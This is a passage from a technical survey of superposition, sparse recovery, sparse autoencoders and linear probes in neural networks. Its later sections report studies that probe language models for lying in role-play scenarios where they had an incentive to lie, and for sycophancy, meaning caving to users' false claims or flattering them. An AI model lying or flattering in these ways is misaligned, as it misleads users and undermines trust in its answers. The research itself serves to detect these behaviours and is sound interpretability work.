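These bounds don't determine which arrangement a network will learn. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with small networks that compressed n features into m dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. An importance weight set how much errors in reconstructing that feature counted.

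When features were active on most inputs, the networks represented each of the m most important ones in its own dimension and dropped the rest. A dropped feature has no direction, so nothing in the layer shows whether it is present. As the features became sparser, the networks stored extra ones in superposition, beginning with the less important. At first they arranged these in opposite pairs, like the +1/−1 pair described earlier.

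With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network arranged the features in more shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. The scores clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, the values for tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. The geometry also depends on the features being similar. When they made one feature in a pentagon much rarer than the others, the network abruptly dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

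The networks kept correlated features perpendicular if there was room, and otherwise placed them close together. If there was too little room even for that, they merged a pair a and b into its average direction, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference. The pairs in this experiment were always active together but had independent values. If they are active on a fraction p of inputs, storing only their sum and reporting half of it for each gives an expected squared error of p/12. Storing a exactly and always reporting zero for b gives p/3, four times as much. Merging therefore gives a lower average error, but it makes a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 indistinguishable from a = b = 0.5.

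A network can merge features even when they are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues point to a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, for a layer that represents two features in one dimension with no bias term. If both features are important and neither is sparse, the best solution can give them nearly the same direction, so the layer stores little more than their sum.

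### When overlap helps

In those toy models, overlap mostly does harm that a ReLU has to filter out. The network in which Prieto and colleagues found "Christmas" aligned with "December" shows how it can help instead when many features are correlated. It compresses lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Before the ReLU and apart from a constant, its reading of word i is

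|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other words. If the words vary together in no more than m independent ways, there are directions for which the sum equals (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ on every ordinary input. A word whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 then supplies 30% of its own reading, and related words supply the other 70%.

The shared solution needs much smaller weights. Its directions have squared lengths that add up to m. Filtering out interference takes directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly n. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing, and so does a very narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues saw words cluster by meaning at a width of 200. The clusters faded at a width of 800 and returned when the researchers added weight decay.

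The months of the year formed a circle, arranged by how often they appear together. No month was perpendicular to any other, yet a linear readout recovered them with an average R² of 0.98. Features can therefore overlap without the layer having merged them. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated pairs collapse, but Prieto and colleagues explain that the difference discarded in those pairs still carried much of the variation. In real text, a moderate number of shared patterns can account for most of the variation among many words.

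Together with the band members' surnames, the word "Beatles" reached an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text, but almost zero when it was the only word present. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the texts containing it. A negative bias and the ReLU suppress false positives when those other words appear without "Beatles". Testing each feature in isolation would normally be a good way to separate two features, but here it would suggest that the layer hardly represents "Beatles" at all.

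The same network used both strategies. At a threshold of 0.5, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The network is far simpler than a language model, and there is not yet a theory of when each strategy prevails.

### Generalizing and identifying

Overlap between similar things may also help a network generalize. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, model this with items such as colours or dates, some of which are closer together than others. In their simplest version, two items have similarity 1 if they lie within a distance ε and 0 otherwise. Nurisso and colleagues call ε the resolution, although a larger ε means coarser distinctions. Let b be the fraction of items within ε of a given item, and assume b is the same for every item.

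In the identification task, a probe matches one of two stored items, and the model must choose which. It has to guess if the other item is also within ε, which happens with probability b, so its accuracy is 1 − b/2. In the generalization task, the probe is a new item and the model must choose the stored item closer to it. It is certain to be right if exactly one of them is within ε, which has probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is therefore

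½ + b(1 − b).

As b increases from 0 to ½, identification accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, while generalization rises from chance to its peak of 75%. With more stored items, identification accuracy falls roughly as 1/(nb), where n is now the number of items. For ten items at b = ½, it is about 20%.

Nurisso and colleagues trained a toy ReLU network on positions around a circle, and its accuracy on the two tasks followed a similar curve, which they derived for a similarity that falls off steadily with distance. When they fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, on photographs of birds, putting more weight on judging which species were evolutionarily close made it worse at identifying the species. Three language models became less accurate at choosing which of two people was born closer to a given year as that year moved away from both birth dates, and two vision-language models showed a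 similar loss with distance in images. The results from these five models are evidence of limited resolution, but not of the trade-off itself. None of the five has more than 12 billion parameters.

The universal laws in the paper's title rest on the assumption that a network uses a single similarity function for both tasks. A network that stored an item's identity separately from its position on the scale could avoid the trade-off, and Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover representations built from parts. Their result is best read as a reason training might leave similar items hard to tell apart even when the layer has room to separate them.

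### Estimating the number of features in a real layer

In a real network, nobody knows n. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. They compute the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each latent, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, and rarely active latents add little to F. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

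On 100 toy models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the value computed from the models' weights. It also gave plausible results for networks that reverse or sort short sequences, whose features are probably not sparse. Compressing these networks never produced more than about one effective feature per neuron, and compressing them past that point made their performance collapse. For an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features (about 11 per neuron), while a plot shows a peak of 10,000 (20 per neuron).

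Either figure suggests heavy packing, but the estimate depends on the autoencoder, the tool whose resolution is in doubt. If the autoencoder merges two of the four equal latents, F drops from 4 to 2.8, even though the network hasn't changed. If it splits one feature into several latents, F rises. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, F levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. They recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed in the same way, rather than as a literal count of features.

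### Storing features and computing them

A layer's features have to come from somewhere, and computing them takes more resources than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that compute n new features, each of which is on when two particular input features are both on. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Since the network's parameters determine which pairs it computes and in what order, there must be a different setting of the parameters for every possible list. The same n pairs can come in n! orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂ n. A network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter has only about m² bits. It follows that n can be at most on the order of

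m² / log m.

For m = 1,000 this is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with m. A similar limit holds if the network is allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. When at most two input features are active, these networks compute any such list exactly with about √n log n neurons.

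This limit is probably more relevant than the exponential one for features that earlier layers had to compute. But Shi and colleagues stress that it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list of its kind, and one particular list may need fewer neurons. For example, a construction by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues computes all pairs of d inputs at once. It has about d²/2 outputs, but its width grows only as √d, apart from logarithmic factors.

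Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether training finds such solutions. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it was computing more features than it had neurons. Later work traced the advantage to the set-up, which mixed the features together in the target output. Without this mixing, networks trained with squared error handled half the features and dropped the rest. Networks trained with a higher power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. In the solution the researchers examined most closely, which was trained on the fourth power, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons.

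## What linear and nonlinear readouts can separate

The layer with two features in one dimension showed that linear representation does not guarantee *linear access*. A layer provides linear access when each feature's value can be recovered as a fixed weighted sum of the activations. Garg and colleagues work out how much wider a layer must be to provide linear access. This matters for the network's own computation as well as for researchers, because a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, as a linear probe does.

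A linear readout's weight vector need not point along the feature's direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. Reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.71 times the value of "happy". But the readout vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1.41) for "happy" return both values exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

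Garg and colleagues go further and construct a layer where linear readouts work even though all the feature directions nearly coincide. They add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout vector. The feature directions then look alike, but the shared vector barely affects the readouts. The construction needs long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. Without that limit on length, high similarity between two feature directions does not prove that a linear readout will merge them.

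### Sparse optimization

A nonlinear readout can use the fact that only a few features are active. Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, shows how much this helps. With suitable feature directions, a width on the order of

k log(n/k)

is enough to recover every k-sparse pattern exactly. Of all the patterns that could produce the activation vector, the readout picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, as in super-resolution.

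Directions are suitable if they satisfy the *restricted isometry* condition, which means that differences between sparse patterns keep roughly their size when the layer turns them into activations. For every vector f with up to 2k nonzero entries, the most that the difference between two k-sparse patterns can have,

(1 − δ)|f|² ≤ |Wf|² ≤ (1 + δ)|f|²,

where W is the matrix of feature directions and δ is a small number. If δ is below 1, no two k-sparse patterns collide. Recovery that also tolerates noise needs a margin, and Vompa cites a proof by Candès that δ below √2 − 1, about 0.41, is enough. Two patterns at distance 1 then produce activation vectors between about 0.77 and 1.19 apart.

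Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once the width is on the order of k log(n/k), but a trained network's directions may not. Shi and colleagues warn that anyone who applies the guarantee to a trained network has to check that its directions satisfy the condition.

One algorithm for this kind of readout is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It looks for the feature values that minimize

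½|h − Wf|² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|).

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the activation vector h, and the second penalizes large feature values, with λ setting the balance. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Set every feature value to zero.
2. Subtract Wf from h. The remainder, called the residual, is what the current values leave unexplained.
3. Take the dot product of the residual with each feature direction, multiply it by a step size η, and add the result to that feature's value.
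4. Move every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.
5. Return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, when the first two features are on at strength 1, dot products followed by a ReLU give 0.5 for each. ISTA with η = 2/3 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.33 for each after the first round, 0.54 after the second, 0.69 after the third and 0.96 after the tenth. The values settle at 0.98 rather than 1 because of the penalty. The third feature's dot product is negative, and since features in this example are never negative, the algorithm keeps it at zero. If negative values were allowed, the algorithm would instead set the third feature to about −1 and the other two to zero, which produces nearly the same activation vector with a smaller sum of absolute values.

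ISTA does better than a single set of weighted sums because it works on the residual. Once it has accounted for a feature, that feature stops interfering with the readings of the others. A faster version, FISTA, extrapolates from its last two estimates in each round. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say it usually needs 100 to 300 rounds for each activation vector.

### What a fixed linear readout needs

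A linear readout applies the same weights to every input, and this makes it need a wider layer. Garg and colleagues consider features with values between −1 and 1 and ask for a readout that recovers all of them to within ε on every k-sparse pattern. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width on the order of k² log n suffices and that a width on the order of

(k²/log k) log(n/k)

is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width. The extra cost comes from having many features active at once, since the width now grows almost as k² instead of k.

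The proof that k² log n dimensions suffice uses a readout along each feature's own direction. If every overlap between two directions is below ε/k, then k active features add less than k × ε/k = ε of interference. The random directions described earlier have overlaps this small once m is at least 4k² ln n / ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of directions and readout vectors. Write bᵢ for the readout vector of feature i. The dot product bᵢ · wⱼ measures how strongly the reading of feature i responds to feature j, and these products form an n × n matrix. Accurate readings require its diagonal entries to be close to 1. Its rank is at most m because the layer has m dimensions. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. For off-diagonal entries below ε/k, the rank must grow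 as k²/log k times the logarithm of the matrix's size.

If the layer is narrower than this, some entries off the diagonal must exceed ε/k. The same is true within any large enough group of features. Garg and colleagues use groups of n/(4k + 1), or about 24,400 features when n is a million and k is 10, and every such group contains a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's reading by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that there are at least 2kn such pairs among all n features, so some reading has at least 2k features that each disturb it by more than ε/k. At least k of them push it in the same direction. If those k features are on and the reading's own feature is off, the reading is wrong by more than ε.

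The same lower bound holds when features are either on or off and the readout only has to detect which ones are on. Garg and colleagues show that it still holds if the readout adds a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU. An increasing function can't reverse the order of two readings, so if a linear reading is sometimes higher without the feature than with it, applying ReLU doesn't fix that. In the one-dimensional example, too, ReLU helped only with estimating values.

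The result also covers a common kind of sparse autoencoder, whose encoder computes each latent by passing a weighted sum plus a constant through a ReLU. Vompa applies the same limit to TopK encoders, which keep only the largest few latents, but the proof doesn't strictly cover them because their cut-off changes with the input.

### The numbers for a million features

With n = 1,000,000, natural logarithms and all constant factors dropped, the formulas give these widths:

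| | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, sufficient: k log(n/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Linear readout, necessary: (k²/log k) log(n/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear readout, sufficient: k² log n | 1,382 | 138,155 |

The constants affect the required width substantially. For ten active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the sufficient width with explicit constants, 4k² ln n / ε², is about 22,000 instead of 1,382. The table therefore shows how the requirements grow but doesn't specify the width a real layer needs.

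Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the difference between linear and nonlinear recovery matters in practice. For 100 active features, they give 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and point out that a typical layer has 4,096, which is in between. But the lower bound by Garg and colleagues assumes that the tolerance ε is larger than k^(3/2) √5 / √n, where k is the number of active features and n is the total number of features. With a million features in total, this minimum is 0.07 for ten active features, which is harmless. For 100 it is 2.24, which is too large to be useful, because a readout that always returned zero would already be within 1 of every feature's value. Applying the theorem to 100 active features with a tolerance of 0.5 would require more than 20 million features in total.

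The version for on/off features has a looser stated condition, k below √n, which the example meets. But its proof relies on Alon's result, and that step as written requires n to be larger than k²(4k + 1), or about four million here. A linear readout may well need far more than 4,096 dimensions in this case, but these theorems do not prove it. Garg and colleagues had smaller values of k in mind, at most on the order of log n, which is about 14 for a million features.

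### Typical inputs

A guarantee for every k-sparse pattern also covers combinations that no text may ever produce, so it could exaggerate how wide a layer has to be. Vompa's guarantee, from September 2026, addresses this by choosing the active features first and drawing the feature directions at random afterwards. With no noise, all n readings are then within ε with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now the chance of failure) if

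m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

The width grows with k instead of k² because overlaps with random signs partly cancel, so the sum of k overlaps is typically √k times a single overlap instead of k times.

For a million features, ten active ones, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 1,529 dimensions, compared with about 22,000 for the worst-case construction. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, it allows 26 active features, while the worst-case construction allows four. Both are guarantees, so a readout may still work with fewer dimensions or more active features.

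Neither guarantee covers the same layer with 100 active features, but a rough calculation can estimate the readout's errors. If every active feature has the value 1, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would miss almost none of the 100 active features, but it would also report about 700 of the million inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would leave about one false report and miss five or six active features. That readout is accurate enough for many purposes, which would be hard to predict from the figure of 20,000.

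Testing a single feature can hide a probe's false detections. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe for any one feature is wrong on only 0.07% of inputs. But if each feature is active on 0.01% of inputs, most of the probe's detections are false.

Vompa's guarantee assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features are active. Vompa simulated many settings, with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials per setting, and found that a closely related formula predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. These simulations also used random directions, so they test the calculation but not the assumption. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

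In a trained network, the directions depend on which features occur together. If ten related features each overlap a readout direction by 0.1 with the same sign, they add 1 to the reading when all are on. With random signs, they would typically change it by about 0.3. Training can also arrange directions so that overlaps cause little error on ordinary inputs but a lot on unusual ones. A million features have more than 10⁵³ combinations of ten, so even if 99% of them can be read accurately, more than 10⁵¹ cannot. The worst-case bound overstates the difficulty of reading typical inputs, but the high-probability guarantee gives little assurance about a particular unusual combination.

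### Unfamiliar combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied what happens when familiar features appear in new combinations. Their smallest example has three features in a plane, with values between 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether f₁ is above ½. The training inputs combine features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and the test inputs combine 1 and 3. The researchers make the first direction twice as long as the other two. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, only one linear rule gets every training input right. It answers yes when

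2f₁ − f₃ > 1.

The f₃ term causes no errors in training, where features 1 and 3 never occur together. On the test inputs, it makes the rule miss every case in which f₁ is above ½ but f₃ is at least 2f₁ − 1. These are half of the positive cases, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A readout that used sparsity could avoid the error, because the activation vector still determines which two features are on.

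The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 synthetic features with random directions, usually with ten active at a time. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. Every feature therefore appeared during training, but feature 1 never appeared with any feature from the second half.

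Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method in two ways. The first score was the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the method's output to decide whether f₁ was above ½. For the second, they matched each true feature with a different output and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 meant the method had recovered every feature up to scale.

FISTA with the true dictionary solved the problem at every size, with about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. Its average correlation was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. The linear probe was trained on the true values of all the features, yet its average correlation dropped to 0.07 at 10,000 features. Its output for feature 1 still ranked a positive test input above a negative one about 93% of the time, so a good result on one feature did not mean that the readout could recover the rest.

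The researchers also varied the width. FISTA with the true dictionary improved abruptly at about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, which suggests a constant of 2 for the first row of the table above. SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5, even in layers where FISTA was almost perfect. A classifier did no better with SAE codes than with the raw activations.

In the test described earlier, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, and the correlations mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to fit them, reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. The SAE's directions had about the right lengths but pointed the wrong way, so the researchers call the dictionary the bottleneck.

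More training data did not fix the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the score for classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000. But at 5,000 features, classical dictionary learning also failed, with a similarity of only about 0.25 between its learned directions and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

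The conclusion about dictionaries is less clear for TopK SAEs. With 100 features, their learned directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA with that dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. The complete TopK SAE scored only 0.35 to 0.45 in the test of training data, so much of its loss at this size seems to come from the encoder. The paper is inconsistent about larger problems. According to the text, the TopK dictionary loses its advantage, but a figure caption gives similarities above 0.9 at every size. The paper is also inconsistent about whether replacing the encoder helps the other SAEs. In one comparison at 5,000 features, the replacement raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4, far below the 0.95 possible with the true dictionary.

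In the three-feature example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer. The encoder then recovered the combinations in its training data almost perfectly, but when features 1 and 3 appeared together for the first time, it encoded them as one of those combinations.

Real language models don't come with a true dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the methods only on practical tasks. They trained classifiers for eight datasets, covering subjects such as news topics, product reviews and the professions of people in biographies. They used activations from Pythia-70M and from Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The average accuracies over three training runs were:

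| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points on each model, which on Pythia-70M is about the size of the variation between runs. The results show that FISTA is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but they do not test the failure found in the synthetic data, because the classifiers never had to handle combinations withheld from training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, and leave building one to future work.

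## How a probe's labels, position and pooling merge concepts

A probe can merge two features even when a linear readout could separate them at that layer. The probe learns what to detect from labelled examples, so if two concepts occur together in those examples, training doesn't teach it to distinguish them.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one activation vector per token. A researcher building a probe chooses the labelled texts, the layer, the token (or several to average over) and the method for fitting a direction to the activation vectors, and each of these choices can merge concepts. The probe's score for a new text is the dot product of the text's activation vector with this direction, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

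### Examples and labels

The simplest way to fit the direction is the *difference of means*, the average vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. If each concept adds a fixed direction to the activation vector when present, its weight in the result is its frequency among the positives minus its frequency among the negatives. A concept therefore has zero weight only if it is equally common in both groups.

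Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the example of a probe for politicians. Suppose that a politician's name activates separate features for politicians, politics and people. The weights then depend on the negative examples:

| Negative examples | Politician | Politics | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people outside politics | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
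| Half such names, half phrases like "the Democratic Party" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names of political journalists | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gurnee and colleagues warn about the first two choices, which confuse politicians with political content and with people in general. The third choice includes a counterexample to each confusion but removes neither. Only the journalists are like the politicians in both ways, since they are people and are associated with political content.

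The positive examples can also be a mixture. Suppose annotators mark a comment as abusive if it contains an insult or a threat, and that 70% of the abusive comments contain only an insult and 30% only a threat. The layer represents insults along a direction a and threats along a direction b, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Harmless comments contain neither. The difference of means is then

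0.7a + 0.3b,

which has length √(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.76. After scaling the direction to length 1, an insult scores 0.7/0.76 ≈ 0.92, a threat scores 0.3/0.76 ≈ 0.39, and a harmless comment scores 0. A threshold of 0.46, halfway to the insults, misses every threat. A threshold of 0.2 catches both kinds without showing which one it caught. The score itself doesn't settle this either if features vary in strength, because a full-strength threat and an insult at 43% strength both score 0.39.

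The usual summary statistic, *AUROC*, does not reveal this problem. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to every score, the probe has an AUROC of 0.975, but at the threshold of 0.46 it detects 99% of insults and only 37% of threats.

### Fitting the direction

The other common method, logistic regression, finds the weights that make the labels most probable. In the noiseless version of the example, with no penalty on large weights, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. This direction is (a + b)/√2, whatever the proportions of insults and threats, and it gives both a score of 0.71. With the same noise as before, a threshold halfway between 0 and that score catches 96% of either kind and wrongly flags 4% of harmless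 comments. Logistic regression therefore solves the problem of the missed threats, but it merges the two concepts completely because it gives them the same score.

Concepts can also cancel. If threats had the direction −a, the difference of means would be 0.7a − 0.3a = 0.4a, and threats would score lower than harmless comments. With equal numbers of insults and threats, the difference would be zero, and abuse would seem to be missing from a layer that represents both. Shi and colleagues note more generally that difference-of-means methods can miss properties that show up only in other aspects of the distribution.

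### Truth and negation

Research on whether language models represent truth provides a real case. Early probes separated true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed when the word "not" was added. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by dividing the apparent truth direction in two. They used statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", together with negated versions, and recorded activations at the final token in layer 12 of Meta's LLaMA3-8B. They then fitted the model

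h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents truth in general, while t_P reverses when the statement is negated.

Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on these learns the sum. Among negated statements, they differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two is

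|t_G|² − |t_P|²,

which means the probe fails on negated statements if the two directions have similar lengths and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P. In tests on topics left out of training, t_G alone separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement.

For statements about cities, t_P could represent whether the city and country match, regardless of any "not" in the sentence. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France", and it is −1 whenever the city and country don't match. An affirmative statement is true exactly when the city and country match, so no probe trained only on affirmative statements could distinguish truth from matching.

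Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the outcome depends on the layer. They trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the earlier model, and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was near 0, so the probes ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers t_G became the larger of the two, and the same kind of probe worked on negated statements. This is the pattern the formula predicts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth. If t_P does represent matching, it makes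 sense that t_P is dominant first, because the model has to compare the names before it can apply the "not".

After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on a single topic can therefore combine truth with something specific to that topic.

The fitting method mattered most on unfamiliar data. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on new topics and on answers the model gave in role-playing scenarios, some of which gave it an incentive to lie. On new topics, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than difference of means (94.6% against 92.2%). On 104 clear lies and truthful answers from the scenarios, logistic regression reached 79%, with a standard deviation of 8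 points between training runs, while difference of means reached 90.5%. Accuracy on statements similar to the training data did not show which probe had learned the more general concept.

### Kinds of sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours that a single probe might combine: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

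In layers 2 to 10, the difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of agreement had an overlap of about 0.99. By layer 25 the overlap had fallen to about 0.07, and in layers 20 to 30 the directions separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97. After layer 30 they moved somewhat closer again. The direction for praise overlapped with the other two by less than 0.2 throughout. A researcher who built the probe in an early layer might have concluded that the model has only one agreement direction.

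The nearly perpendicular directions at layer 25 don't require a special feature for sycophantic agreement. Suppose the layer has one feature for agreeing with the user and another, equally strong and perpendicular, for giving a wrong answer, and each is either 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally common, sycophantic agreement has both features at 1, while the other three cases average 1/3 on each, so the difference of means is (2/3, 2/3). For genuine agreement, which has only the first feature, the difference is (2/3, −2/3), which is perpendicular to (2/3, 2/3). The result shows that the layer distinguishes the two behaviours, but not which features it uses to do so.

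Vennemeyer and colleagues treated sycophantic agreement as one behaviour. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided it further. In factual sycophancy the model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. For each kind they collected 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't. GPT-5 assigned the labels, and a human who checked 100 conversations agreed with 88% of them. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on one kind, the other or an equal mixture, with these AUROCs:

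| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B, factual | Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | Gemma-3-12B, factual | Gemma-3-12B, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual only | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion only | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Gemma seems to represent the two kinds similarly, and its two difference-of-means directions had an overlap of 0.84. In Llama the overlap was −0.11, and a probe trained on one kind did much worse on the other. The bottom row doesn't show this difference, because Llama's combined probe scored 0.92 on both kinds, much like the logistic regression probe for insults and threats. Only training on one kind and testing on the other showed that the label covered two things.

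Baez and colleagues caution that the two sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, despite controls for topic, length and phrasing. Such differences could also make a probe transfer badly, so they may explain part of the gap in Llama.

### The choice of token

The same label can also pick out different concepts at different tokens. Chat models normally refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so we can't tell whether a probe trained on typical examples has found harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. For example, "how to kill the lights in my room" is harmless but could look dangerous.

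In three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed text that the chat system adds to mark the end of the user's turn. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the exceptions, meaning harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness, but at the end of the added text they grouped by whether the model refused.

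The added text also affects behaviour. Without it, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Earlier work had usually taken the refusal direction from the final position, and often assumed that it represented harmfulness. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second overlapped by only about 0.1. The two directions also had opposite effects when the researchers added either one to a model's activations and asked whether a request could cause harm.

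The grouping shows which concept dominates at each position, but the other concept could still be present there. A probe trained only on requests that the model refuses, some harmful and some harmless, could look directly for harmfulness at the final position.

### Averaging over tokens

Concepts such as "this text is French" apply to many tokens, so researchers often average the activation vectors over a whole text before fitting the probe. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe fitted to these averages can't distinguish a feature for French from one for French nouns or French verbs, because almost any French text contains both. When they found individual neurons that seemed to detect French, they recorded each neuron's activation on every token to rule out the possibility that it responded only to a narrower feature such as French nouns.

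Averaging over tokens can give two texts the same value even when the layer represents them differently. A feature with strength 1 on two of 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, and so does a feature with strength 0.1 on all 20, so a probe that receives only the average can't distinguish them. Averaging also dilutes brief features in long texts. A threat that appears on one token out of 1,000 adds only 0.001 of its strength to the average. Taking the maximum preserves the strength of a brief feature, but then one quoted French word can count as much as a whole French document.

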